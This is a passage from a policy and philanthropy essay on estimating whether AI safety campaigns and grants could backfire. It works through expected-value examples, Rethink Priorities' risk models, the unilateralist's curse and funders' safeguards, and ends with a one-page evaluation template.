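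SB 53 may therefore have helped safety in one state and harmed it in another. Illinois has since passed its own law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* groups with the other two because all three rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. Whether SB 53 helped there depends on what Illinois would have done without it. If no stronger bill had a real chance of passing, copying California made AI safer.

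Campaigners can ask the same question before they accept a compromise. A weak law does the most damage when a stronger one is close to passing, either in the same state or in another state that might copy the weak one. It does much less when the alternative is no law, as it probably was in California in 2025. Campaigners can also ask for a fixed date on which the legislature must review the law's thresholds, so that strengthening it doesn't have to wait for another accident.

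## Putting gains and harms into one estimate

If SB 53 strengthened safety in California and weakened it in New York, an overall verdict has to put both effects on one scale. The usual way to do this is to calculate an expected value, the average of a project's possible results, with each result weighted by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here p is the probability of each outcome and v is its value, which is negative if the outcome is harmful.

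### A campaign with a one-in-five chance of harm

Suppose a group campaigns for a law on reporting AI incidents. There is a 50 per cent chance that the law passes and prevents ten serious accidents over the next decade, and a 30 per cent chance that the campaign changes nothing. There is also a 20 per cent chance that it provokes companies into getting an older safety rule repealed, which causes L extra accidents. The expected number of accidents prevented is:

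EV = 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.2 × L = 5 − 0.2L

| Extra accidents if the campaign backfires (L) | Expected value | Expected value if the evaluator leaves out losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +3 | +5 |
| 25 | 0 | +5 |
| 30 | −1 | +5 |

An evaluator who looks only for successes would report +5 every time, even when the campaign does more harm than good on average. The break-even figure of 25 is useful because L is hard to estimate. The group may not know whether a repeal would cause 8 accidents or 14, but if it is confident that the number is well below 25, it knows the estimate is positive.

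### Where the numbers come from

Past cases are the best starting point for estimating the 20 per cent. The evaluator should list similar campaigns before checking how they ended, because people remember disasters better than campaigns that came to nothing. Working out which ones backfired requires process tracing, which usually gives a probability instead of a yes or no, so a case can count as a fraction. Suppose there were 20 campaigns. The evaluator is sure that two provoked a repeal, and gives four others a 50 per cent chance of having done so. Those four count as two, so the total is four in 20, or 20 per cent.

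With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 8 to 42 per cent. If L is 25, the campaign's expected value could be anywhere from +3 to about −5. The evaluator should report the whole range, since the middle figure of zero alone would wrongly suggest that the campaign hardly matters.

Outside forecasters can correct for the optimism of the project's staff. They should answer before hearing each other's views, and the question should have an answer that can be checked later, such as whether a legislator will introduce a repeal bill by a certain date. They will be much less help in estimating L, because even after a repeal nobody can directly observe how many accidents it caused.

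People often set these inputs informally. The think tank Rethink Priorities runs a model that reduces the estimated value of work outside AI by 40 per cent, because AI may make that work pointless. A staff member said the figure combined personal judgement with answers from several people who work on AI or on comparing causes. The staff member hoped to replace it with a formal survey or a Delphi panel, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own.

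Choosing between projects adds another error, known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose 100 proposals are all worth zero, and estimates of their value are typically off by about 5 in either direction. The best-looking proposal will probably have an estimate of about +12, and a funder who picks it will get a project worth nothing. The charity evaluator GiveWell tries to correct for this and checks its models against outside evidence, expert opinion and track records. But it admits in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it doesn't know whether its corrections are right, because it seldom learns the true values.

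Inputs can also be related. Suppose the chance of a repeal is equally likely to be 10 or 30 per cent, and the loss is equally likely to be 10 or 40 accidents. The averages are 20 per cent and 25 accidents, which give an expected value of zero. But a rich opponent is more likely to win a repeal and can also repeal more. If the higher chance always comes with the higher loss, the expected value is −1.5.

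### How Rethink Priorities models backfire

Few cost-effectiveness models include a chance of doing harm, but the cross-cause model that Rethink Priorities released in 2023 does. It compares spending on global health, animal welfare and preventing human extinction by running 150,000 simulations of each project. Each simulation draws a number for every input and then a random outcome for the project, which can achieve its full value, achieve nothing or do harm.

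The default settings for a very large AI safety project, costing at least $8 billion, were:

- a 97.3 per cent chance of having no effect
- if it had an effect, a 70 per cent chance that the effect was good and a 30 per cent chance that it was bad
- a bad effect that raised the risk of extinction by 30 per cent as much as a good one would have lowered it.

The project therefore had about a 1.9 per cent chance of helping and a 0.8 per cent chance of doing harm. With these settings, the expected harm cancels about 13 per cent of the expected gain. If a bad effect were as large as a good one, it would cancel 43 per cent.

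Staff could not agree on the right values for these settings and told a reader to put "very little trust" in the defaults. The results are also unstable when the model counts effects far into the future. The average can be positive in one run of 150,000 simulations and negative in the next, and it stabilizes only after billions.

Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities was more cautious, counting only benefits to people over the next 120 to 180 years. Duffy modelled 12 versions of a $100 million project to reduce existential risk. Three of them show how much the chance of backfire matters. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

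| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 5 | Scenario 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any effect | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that an effect is good | 55% | 55% | 90% |
| Size of a bad effect, relative to a good one | 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Risk reduction per $1 billion if the effect is good, in basis points | 0.5 to 5 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 |
| Healthy years of life gained per $1,000, on average | 13 | 200 | 374 |
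| Value to a funder slightly averse to wasting money or doing harm | Negative | Negative | Positive |

Scenarios 5 and 6 differ only in the chance that an effect is good. Raising that chance from 55 to 90 per cent nearly doubles the average benefit. For comparison, Duffy estimated that malaria nets provide about 19 healthy years per $1,000 spent.

The inputs guarantee that all 12 projects have a positive expected value, because they make every effect more likely to be good than bad and never make a bad effect larger than a good one. With a 55 per cent chance of a good effect, the expected value would turn negative if bad effects were on average more than 1.22 times as large as good ones. It is easy to imagine a difference that large in AI policy, where a campaign for a small improvement could provoke Congress into overriding every state AI law.

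The last row of the table depends on the funder's attitude to risk. Duffy's slightly risk-averse funder gives extra weight to the possibility that their own money achieves nothing or makes things worse. For seven of the 12 projects, any effect has a 45 per cent chance of being bad, and this funder would rather do nothing than pay for any of the seven. Whether the funder is right is a moral question. Someone hurt in an AI accident has little reason to care whether a grant caused the accident or failed to prevent it, but many people think that causing harm is worse.

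In the talk *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), Hayley Clatterbuck, a philosopher who worked on the same research, concludes that a project that would reduce risk enormously can be worth funding even if it has a fair chance of backfiring. For projects with more realistic effects, she says, the chance and consequences of backfire matter a great deal.

### When the answer depends on attitudes to risk

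In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund that uses a successor to the 2023 model to divide donations between causes. One possible recipient is Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund. The new model scores each recipient under several "risk profiles", defined in Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund*. The neutral profile is ordinary expected value, while "Downside Critical" multiplies every outcome below zero by five. Under "Downside Critical", the campaign's expected value would fall from 5 − 0.2L to 5 − L, so the campaign would break even at a loss of 5 accidents instead of 25.

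Another profile, "Upside Skeptical", ignores most of the value in the best 2.5 per cent of simulated outcomes, which can turn a positive estimate negative. Suppose a project has a 1 per cent chance of gaining 2,000 units of value, a 9 per cent chance of losing 100, and a 90 per cent chance of having no effect. Its expected value is +11, but without the 1 per cent chance of a gain it is about −9.

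The same thing happens to the AI fund in Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*. The model scores recipients for a donor who cares only about humans but gives some weight to the very distant future. The AI fund scores +1.10 × 10³⁰ under the neutral profile and −2.71 × 10³¹ under the sceptical one. The score for GiveWell's global health fund changes little, from 20,024 under the neutral profile to 19,796 under the sceptical one.

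The negative score is not evidence that the AI fund does harm. The enormous numbers come from counting all the people who might live if humanity survives, and both scores depend on uncertain guesses about how often grants raise or lower the risk of extinction. The scores do show that, in this model, the case for the fund depends almost entirely on a few very good outcomes. Rethink Priorities has received grants from both Longview and Coefficient Giving, though the sceptical score is unfavourable to Longview.

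The new model also assumes that extra money achieves less and less, but Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* acknowledges that the model does not distinguish between a falling chance of success and a rising chance of backfire. That difference matters for AI policy. Suppose L is 10 and the campaign doubles its budget. The extra money might have only a 30 per cent chance of success and the usual 20 per cent chance of backfire. Or it might have the usual 50 per cent chance of success but a 40 per cent chance of backfire, because a bigger campaign attracts more opponents. The expected value is +1 either way. If losses count five times as much as gains, the first case scores −7 and the second −15.

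### Grants that share a risk

A funder could calculate the expected value of every grant correctly and still misjudge the total risk. Suppose ten grants each have a 10 per cent chance of a scandal. If the scandals are independent, they are very unlikely to hit all ten grants, but if all ten groups depend on the same funder, a single scandal about that funder would damage them all.

| | Independent scandals | One shared scandal |
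|---|---|---|
| Expected number of damaged grants | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no damage | 35% | 90% |
| Chance of damage to two or more grants | 26% | 10% |
| Chance of damage to all ten | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 |

Damage to all ten grants is probably more than ten times as bad as damage to one. When one think tank loses its reputation, congressional staff can ask another, but if all ten do, nobody may be left to argue for a safety bill. If the damage were exactly ten times as bad, the expected loss would be the same in both portfolios. Suppose instead that damage to one grant causes a loss of 10 units, but damage to all ten causes a loss of 150 rather than 100. The expected loss is then 10 units with independent scandals and 15 with a shared one.

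AI governance is closer to the second portfolio than most charitable fields are. Politico's 2023 story about Open Philanthropy drew in the Horizon Fellowship, RAND and several congressional offices at once, mainly because they shared a funder.

Rethink Priorities notes that a single bad action in policy can also harm related projects and that this may matter most for AI grants, but its model doesn't capture the effect. Suppose each of the ten grants has an expected value of +3 before counting a 2 per cent chance that it leads to a blunder, which would reduce the value of all ten by 20 units each. A funder who counts only the damage to the grant itself subtracts 0.4 (2 per cent of 20) and gets +2.6. But the total damage would be 200 units, so the funder should subtract 4, which leaves −1. Counting only each grant's damage to itself, the funder would approve all ten, even though their combined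 expected value is negative.

A funder can deal with this by listing the few events that could damage many grants and estimating each of them once, for the whole portfolio. The estimate for a single grant should then include how much that grant raises the chance of such an event.

### Paying for success afterwards

Some people have proposed that funders pay for good results after they happen, when it is easier to tell what worked. The Astral Codex Ten post *Impact Markets* explains one version. Someone with an idea for a charitable project sells shares in it, called impact certificates, to investors who hope to make a profit. If the project succeeds, a foundation rewards the investors by buying their certificates.

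The problem is that a certificate can't be worth less than zero, so investors lose what they paid whether the project does harm or has no effect. Suppose a foundation pays $1 million for each accident prevented, and investors can choose between two campaigns.

| | Chance of preventing ten accidents | Chance of causing 30 | Expected accidents prevented | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky campaign | 50% | 20% | −1 | $5 million |
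| Safe campaign | 40% | 0% | +4 | $4 million |

The investors will prefer the risky campaign, although it causes accidents on average. They estimate its value at +5, as would an evaluator who left out losses. A market could also attract projects that careful funders had rejected as too dangerous.

Ordinary companies have a similar problem, since shareholders can't lose more than they invest. But a company that injures people may have to pay damages, while people usually can't sue a think tank for provoking a bad law.

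One proposed remedy is for foundations to pay no more than a project seemed to be worth when it began. The risky campaign would then earn nothing even if it succeeded. But a single careless buyer can undermine this. If investors see a 10 per cent chance that some foundation will pay the full price, the risky campaign's certificates are still worth $500,000 to them.

James Payor suggested requiring insurance that pays out if a project turns out to be harmful. Insurers would have to put down collateral, so somebody would bear the loss. This could work for moderate harms that people can measure. However, it requires accurate valuations of both good and bad projects, and no insurer could hold enough collateral to cover a global catastrophe. People still disagree about whether founding OpenAI did more good than harm, so an insurer would probably have struggled to settle a claim over it.

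Impact Markets, a three-person team running a contest of this kind, responded to the objection by promising to consult more widely and to warn similar projects about the problem. It continued its current contest but decided not to hold another that July.

The objection is about incentives, and isn't evidence that these markets have paid for harmful projects. It also applies to more familiar ways of giving money. A prize for the most influential policy report rewards influence whether or not the policy was good. A funder who renews grants only to groups whose bills pass treats a group that provoked a disaster the same as one that was merely unlucky.

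### When nobody can justify a probability

All these estimates assume someone can give each outcome a reasonable probability. The philosopher Hilary Greaves has questioned whether anyone can do that for long-run effects. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes the traffic, which may change when some couple conceives a child, and that child could grow up to be a tyrant. Greaves thinks this sort of ignorance is harmless because not helping is just as likely to produce a tyrant, and the two possibilities cancel out.

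Greaves identifies a more serious problem, which she calls complex cluelessness, where there are real arguments on both sides and no good way to weigh them. For example, malaria nets save lives, which affects the size of later populations, and there are reasons to think this could be good or bad for the distant future. A federal AI regulator raises the same difficulty because it might help a future government handle an emergency or help a future dictator control the technology.

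DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that people haven't thought of many of the consequences of their actions, which adds to the difficulty of weighing the ones they know about. Calculating an ordinary expected value requires a complete list of possible outcomes, which nobody has. Intuition is also a poor guide to what is missing, because people keep discovering considerations that reverse their earlier conclusions. DiGiovanni therefore replaces the single expected value with an imprecise one that allows for unknown consequences, and argues that we can't use such values to determine which action is better overall.

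Suppose the campaign's foreseeable effects add up to +3. Its unforeseen effects could add anything from −100 to +100, and nobody can justify treating one part of that range as more likely than another. The total then lies between −97 and +103, so we can't tell whether it is positive or negative.

An undetermined sign is different from a value of zero. If the campaign and doing nothing were exactly equal, preventing one more accident would make the campaign better. But if the total lies between −97 and +103, preventing one more accident only moves the range to between −96 and +104, so the sign is still undetermined. This conclusion is also more radical than Karnofsky's odds of just over 50 per cent, which slightly favour one side.

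In June 2026, DiGiovanni summarised the argument in *Cluelessness* and asked for criticism. Several replies appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as competition entries.

*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* accepts that cluelessness is a serious problem, but objects to judging actions by their expected effect on global welfare. It recommends starting with the reasons for and against a particular action. For example, a think tank has a good reason not to publish a report it knows is misleading, however the report might affect the distant future. People can use this approach to decide what to do, but it answers a different question, because an action can have good reasons behind it and still make the world worse in the long run.

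*The Train to Arbitraryland* points out that there is no clear line between problems people understand well enough to trust their best guess and problems where they should suspend judgement. It also argues that people are not clueless in at least some contrived situations. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks cluelessness is universal, but it helps less with AI policy, where many arguments point in opposite directions. Even without a clear line, some problems can still fall clearly on one side or the other.

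People may also have reasons to help that don't depend on the total effect on the world. *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness* discusses the idea that we can care for people we love without knowing the distant consequences of our actions, and might help strangers in the same way. This reasoning supports preventing accidents that would soon hurt identifiable people. It is less useful to someone who works on AI mainly to help future generations survive.

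A more practical response is to set aside the effects nobody can assess and judge a project on the rest. The model behind Rethink Priorities' new fund partly does this. It combines 14 sets of moral and factual assumptions, and five of them, which together carry 30 per cent of the total weight, exclude effects more than 100 years away.

The weakness of this approach is that someone has to decide which effects to set aside. A reader asked Rethink Priorities why its model includes effects more than 500 years away but leaves out soil insects, which farming reforms might affect in huge numbers. Staff replied that researchers have established ways to model extinction risk and broadly agree that reducing it is good, while nobody knows whether the reforms help or hurt the insects. That distinction is reasonable but doesn't fully answer the worry, because people can agree that extinction would be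 bad without knowing whether a particular AI law makes it more or less likely.

### What an evaluator can still report

Even if DiGiovanni is right, an evaluator can estimate a project's effect on a specific outcome over a limited period. For the reporting campaign, that outcome could be the number of serious accidents over ten years. The ranges given earlier for the chance and size of a repeal would produce estimates from +4 to −7. The evaluator can add that the result depends mainly on how likely opponents are to win a repeal, and give the break-even point.

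The long-run effects belong on a separate line, with the main arguments in each direction and no number. Writing zero there would imply that the good and bad effects balance, which is a much stronger claim than saying that nobody knows. A reader who accepts the unawareness argument will not treat the ten-year estimate as a measure of the campaign's total effect on the world, but can still use it to judge whether the campaign achieved its goals.

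## Deciding whether to fund, change or stop a project

The estimate for the incident-reporting campaign ranged from preventing four accidents to causing seven. A funder considering that range has options besides funding or rejecting the campaign.

| Choice | When it makes sense | What it could mean for the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | The project looks good across most of the range, or more information wouldn't change the decision | Start now, because even strong opponents could do little damage |
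| Run a small trial | A trial could show whether the project helps or harms, without doing much damage itself | Propose the rule in one state and watch how companies respond |
| Redesign | Most of the harm comes from one step that the group can remove | Write the bill so that it doesn't reopen the older safety rule |
| Wait | Useful information will arrive anyway, and waiting costs little | Let a similar bill elsewhere reach a vote first |
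| Stop | The project looks harmful, and no cheap test or change would fix it | Drop the campaign because opponents already have the votes for a repeal |

### What a trial is worth

Suppose the two ends of the range depend on how strong the campaign's opponents are. The campaign prevents four accidents on average if they are weak and causes seven if they are strong. The two cases are equally likely, so going ahead would cause 1.5 additional accidents on average, and doing nothing is better.

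Now suppose a trial in one state would correctly show whether opponents are weak or strong four times out of five. If the group goes national only when the trial suggests they are weak, the expected value is:

0.5 × 0.8 × 4 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 7 = +0.9

The trial is worth running if its downsides, including the delay, are equivalent to less than 0.9 accidents. But if strong opponents would cause only one accident instead of seven, the expected value is +1.5 with or without the trial, so the group should skip the trial and start the project.

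A trial also has to be small enough that any backlash stays limited. SB 1047 was only a state bill, yet OpenAI, Google, Meta and members of Congress opposed it. Reading lobbying records or talking to a trade association's staff might reveal nearly as much as a trial without provoking opposition.

A project whose effects can be reversed needs less evidence beforehand. An advocacy group can withdraw an advertisement, but it can't make companies disband a lobbying group they formed in response. Waiting can also be irreversible. If a committee will finish its bill in June, waiting until July amounts to deciding not to take part.

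### When several groups could act

The decision is harder when other groups could run the same project. Suppose a campaign would do harm, and ten groups each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 per cent. In general, for N groups that each have a probability p of making the mistake:

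P(at least one acts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It can arise even when every group is well-meaning, unbiased and right nine times out of ten, because the most optimistic group decides what happens. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so, but one release was enough to start a plague.

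A group can partly correct for the curse on its own by asking what it would mean if everyone else had considered the project and declined. In one of the paper's examples, projects are as likely to be good as bad, and a group's typical error is as large as the typical difference between projects. If only one group could carry out the project, it should go ahead if it estimates the project's value to be above zero. If two groups could, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54 times the typical error, and if four could, at least the full typical error.

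*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse is not a flaw in collective action as such, since people who reason this way largely avoid it. That is fair, but reasoning this way requires knowing roughly how many others have considered the idea, and groups seldom announce the projects they decided against.

The 65 per cent figure also depends on the groups' mistakes being independent. AI governance groups often share a funder and assumptions, which makes their mistakes more alike. If all ten always made the same mistake, the chance of a harmful campaign would be only 10 per cent, but the groups could not catch one another's mistakes.

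### Consultation and the danger of a veto

Consulting the other groups is the obvious remedy, and how well it works depends heavily on the rule for settling disagreements. In this table, each of ten groups has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging a project, whether the project is good or harmful.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Chance that a good project does not |
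|---|---|---|
| Any group may act | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Any group may block | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |
| At least six must approve | About 1 in 7,000 | About 1 in 600 |

Giving everyone a veto reverses the unilateralist's curse, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, because one person's mistake can then block a good project. Their examples include the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. A vote is much better at both stopping harmful projects and letting good ones proceed, though its advantage would be smaller in real groups, whose members' mistakes would be more alike.

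An advocacy group can ask several informed people for objections by a fixed date and require each objector to explain how the harm would happen. Without the deadline, one person can block a project by asking for another meeting. The group then makes its own decision, but treats broad opposition as strong evidence that it is wrong. This is more realistic than giving rivals a vote on the group's plans, which few groups will do.

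Consultation can be quick even on a large scale. In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. Seven months later, in February 1975, they met at Asilomar and agreed on guidelines for resuming it. But a bill's supporters may not have seven months, and they can't ask its opponents to pause too.

### What funders and reviewers do

In Open Philanthropy's 2020 account of its AI governance grants, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that sign risk was often reason enough not to prioritise a goal. Even the work that Muehlhauser singled out as helpful usually carried some of that risk. The account also endorses "hits-based giving", which accepts many failures for a few big successes. But the risk it accepts there is that Open Philanthropy will never fund anything as valuable as the 1991 law on Soviet weapons, not that its grants will do harm.

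Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, asked applicants for AI governance grants to identify the main ways their projects could fail or do damage. It wanted only the important risks, in order of priority. Staff considered these risks mostly at the second stage, after assessing a short first application for its strategy and the applicant's record and judgement. They sometimes consulted outside advisers.

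Coefficient Giving usually funded a new group for only one or two years, then considered renewal once it had more evidence of success. This staged funding limits how much a funder spends on a mistake. It would limit harm better if the funder also checked whether the group had caused damage before renewing its grant.

Independent reviewers say less about harm. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) drew on the 2024 and 2025 grant rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the donor Jaan Tallinn created and Mowshowitz advised. The post rates groups as high, medium or low confidence, and even a low rating is meant as praise. A group may be missing because it seemed a poor use of money, because there was no time to investigate it, or because it asked not to appear, and readers can't tell which. Mowshowitz does name one specific danger, that the youth group Encode might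 drift towards left-wing causes, but judges the group worth the risk.

Mowshowitz was more open about harm in the comments on *Zvi’s Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, which covers the fund's 2021 grants. The fund gave money to the AI Objectives Institute although Mowshowitz thought the group's work was harmful. A co-founder replied that the group had probably explained itself badly and was trying to avoid a political agenda. Mowshowitz would not have named the group if it had not received funding, because even bad publicity can help a charity. As one reader objected, not naming such groups also leaves other donors without a warning.

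People can disagree completely about whether a project does more good than harm. In a comment on Michael Dickens's *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), someone seeking grants for a different project wrote that PauseAI was "likely to be net-negative" and could not avoid actions that might badly backfire. Dickens nevertheless donated to PauseAI US. The commenter had worked with PauseAI, so they may have known things that Dickens did not, but they were also competing for donations.

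Experts also disagree about which projects to fund. *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program* describes the blogger Scott Alexander's experience giving away $1.5 million after sorting through 656 applications on many subjects. Three proposals received the highest possible rating from one evaluator and the lowest from another. In some cases, one evaluator saw a useful way to work with viruses and the other saw a tool for bioterrorism. An average score would have hidden the warning, so a funder should read the reasons behind the lowest rating before deciding.

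Alexander also found that funders often rely on one another's judgement. If ten donors all trust the same expert, their agreement reflects only that expert's opinion.

None of these reviewers gave a probability that a particular group would do harm. Rethink Priorities includes such a probability in its model, but for AI safety spending in general. A reviewer who wrote "10 to 30 per cent, mainly because of the group's protests" would give donors an estimate they could question and later check.

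### Safeguards and what they cost

**Disclosing funders** makes it harder for a reporter to present a grant as a secret. It also shows opponents who funds whom, and some donors will give only anonymously. Revealing the funding links is usually the smaller of these two problems, because critics have already traced much of the money. A group can publish its main funders and say what influence they have over its conclusions.

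In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser credits most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people working behind the scenes for years, rather than to high-profile public communication. Quiet work gives opponents less to react to, but it can look like a conspiracy if exposed, as happened when RAND's licensing proposal leaked.

**Spreading funding** protects groups from a scandal at one donor. Mowshowitz thinks IAPS, for example, would benefit most from money unconnected to Coefficient Giving. But Stefan Schubert warned in a comment on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* (2022) that having more funders makes it more likely that someone will pay for a harmful project. If each funder has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving it, going from one funder to five independent ones raises the chance that it gets funded from 10 to 41 per cent. The same change also makes a good project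 less likely to get nothing. If each funder has a 40 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, that risk falls from 40 to 1 per cent.

This trade-off may soon matter more. In *Nonprofit Links, 6/23/2026*, Kling (2026) quotes a rough estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees intend to give an extra $37 billion a year, though much of that may go to other causes. New donors won't add independent judgement if they all follow the same adviser. In 2025, more than 20 other philanthropists were interested in Coefficient Giving's recommendations on AI risks.

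*Issues with centralised grantmaking* proposes that funders tell applicants openly when they think a project could do harm, and offer them a call with a specialist. Coefficient Giving did not usually give feedback on first applications, so rejected applicants could not tell whether staff had found their idea weak or dangerous. Explaining takes staff time and invites arguments, but it is worth doing for the few projects that worry a funder most.

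**Working with both parties** makes it less likely that one election will undo all of a group's work. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, call it a mistake to frame safety as a partisan issue. But working with both parties also means making narrower demands, and sometimes having allies who oppose the group's own bills. Mowshowitz recommends the Foundation for American Innovation partly because it can talk to Republicans. One of its staff, Dean Ball, was perhaps the most important opponent of SB 1047 before he joined.

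**Testing messages** can catch wording that frightens or annoys people before a campaign spends millions on it. But surveys of voters can't show how a lobbyist will react, and the most persuasive message may not be the most accurate. Having a critic help write the questions guards against slanted ones. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, ran a poll on SB 1047 with Ball, a critic of the bill.

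**Asking critics to review drafts** can expose a bad clause while it is still easy to change. But it also gives opponents advance notice, and a critic may leak the draft or try to weaken it. A group can reduce these risks by sending only the disputed passages and asking specific questions. Funders can also pay for criticism. Open Philanthropy gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its views on AI risk, according to Berger and Oehlsen.

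**Putting review dates into laws** gives legislators a set time to fix mistakes, such as a compute threshold that no longer covers the most capable models, but it also gives opponents a set time to attack the law. The danger is greatest when the law expires without a renewal vote, because opponents then only have to delay the vote. Keeping the law in force until legislators agree on changes is safer for the law's supporters, but it also means a bad law will last longer.

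### The case against too much caution

Doing nothing can allow harm, though people who demand proof that a project is safe often treat it as harmless. In the campaign example, doing nothing scores zero only because it is the baseline, and every accident that a good campaign could have prevented still happens.

Opponents don't wait for funders to evaluate a project. Andreessen Horowitz announced its political spending before SB 1047 was introduced, so safety groups would probably have faced a well-funded opponent even if they had stayed quiet.

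Institutions also tend to punish harmful grants more than missed opportunities, because a scandal can be traced to a grant, while few people notice when a funder declines to support a useful law. A funder can correct for this bias by recording the projects it rejected as too risky and checking a few years later what happened to the problems they were meant to address.

Some historical cases support acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their advice to conform might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too hostile to dissent for other reasons. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats the historical record as a reason to reject the advice.

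In a similar case in AI, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and risked what looked like most of his net worth to keep the right to criticise it. According to Mowshowitz, this led to others at OpenAI becoming free to speak too. Such cases justify an exception for people who reveal wrongdoing that their colleagues have an interest in hiding. They are a weaker reason to make an exception for a group that ignores advice from others who share its aims.

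Urgency can be real, but fundraisers have a reason to stress it. Coefficient Giving, for example, describes a "narrow window of opportunity" for AI safety donations while seeking new donors. A deadline is a good reason to decide sooner with less evidence, but it does not make a harmful project any better.

### A one-page evaluation template

The group should fill in this page before it starts and update it on fixed dates without deleting earlier answers. The example uses the reporting campaign, with invented details. Its stopping condition covers what the group should do next, because ending a campaign will not stop its opponents.

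| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aim and period | One outcome that someone can measure, and by when | Fewer serious AI accidents over ten years |
| Without the project | What would probably happen anyway | No reporting law, and the older safety rule stays |
| Harm chain | Each step from the project to the damage | Campaign alarms companies; they organise; they win a repeal of the older rule; accidents rise |
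| Evidence | What supports or weakens each step, and who supplied it | About four of 20 similar campaigns provoked a repeal; lobbying records show no repeal effort yet |
| Probability range | Low and high estimates, and whose they are | Outside forecasters give a 10 to 30 per cent chance of repeal |
| Size and overall result | Range of damage, net result and break-even point | 10 to 40 extra accidents if repeal happens; overall, from 4 prevented to 7 caused; at a 20 per cent chance of repeal, breaks even at 25 |
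| Shared risks | Events that would also damage other projects | Nine other groups have the same main funder |
| Others' judgement | Who else could act, who declined and why | Two groups declined, both fearing a repeal |
| Decision | Go ahead, trial, redesign, wait or stop, and what the group could not undo | Redesign the bill, then try one state; the group could not undo a national industry campaign |
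| Condition for stopping | A visible event, a date, who decides and what happens next | If a repeal bill gets a hearing by 1 September 2027, the director ends the campaign and moves staff to defending the older rule |
| Long-run effects | Main arguments each way, with no number | Better information for officials; more power for a future government |
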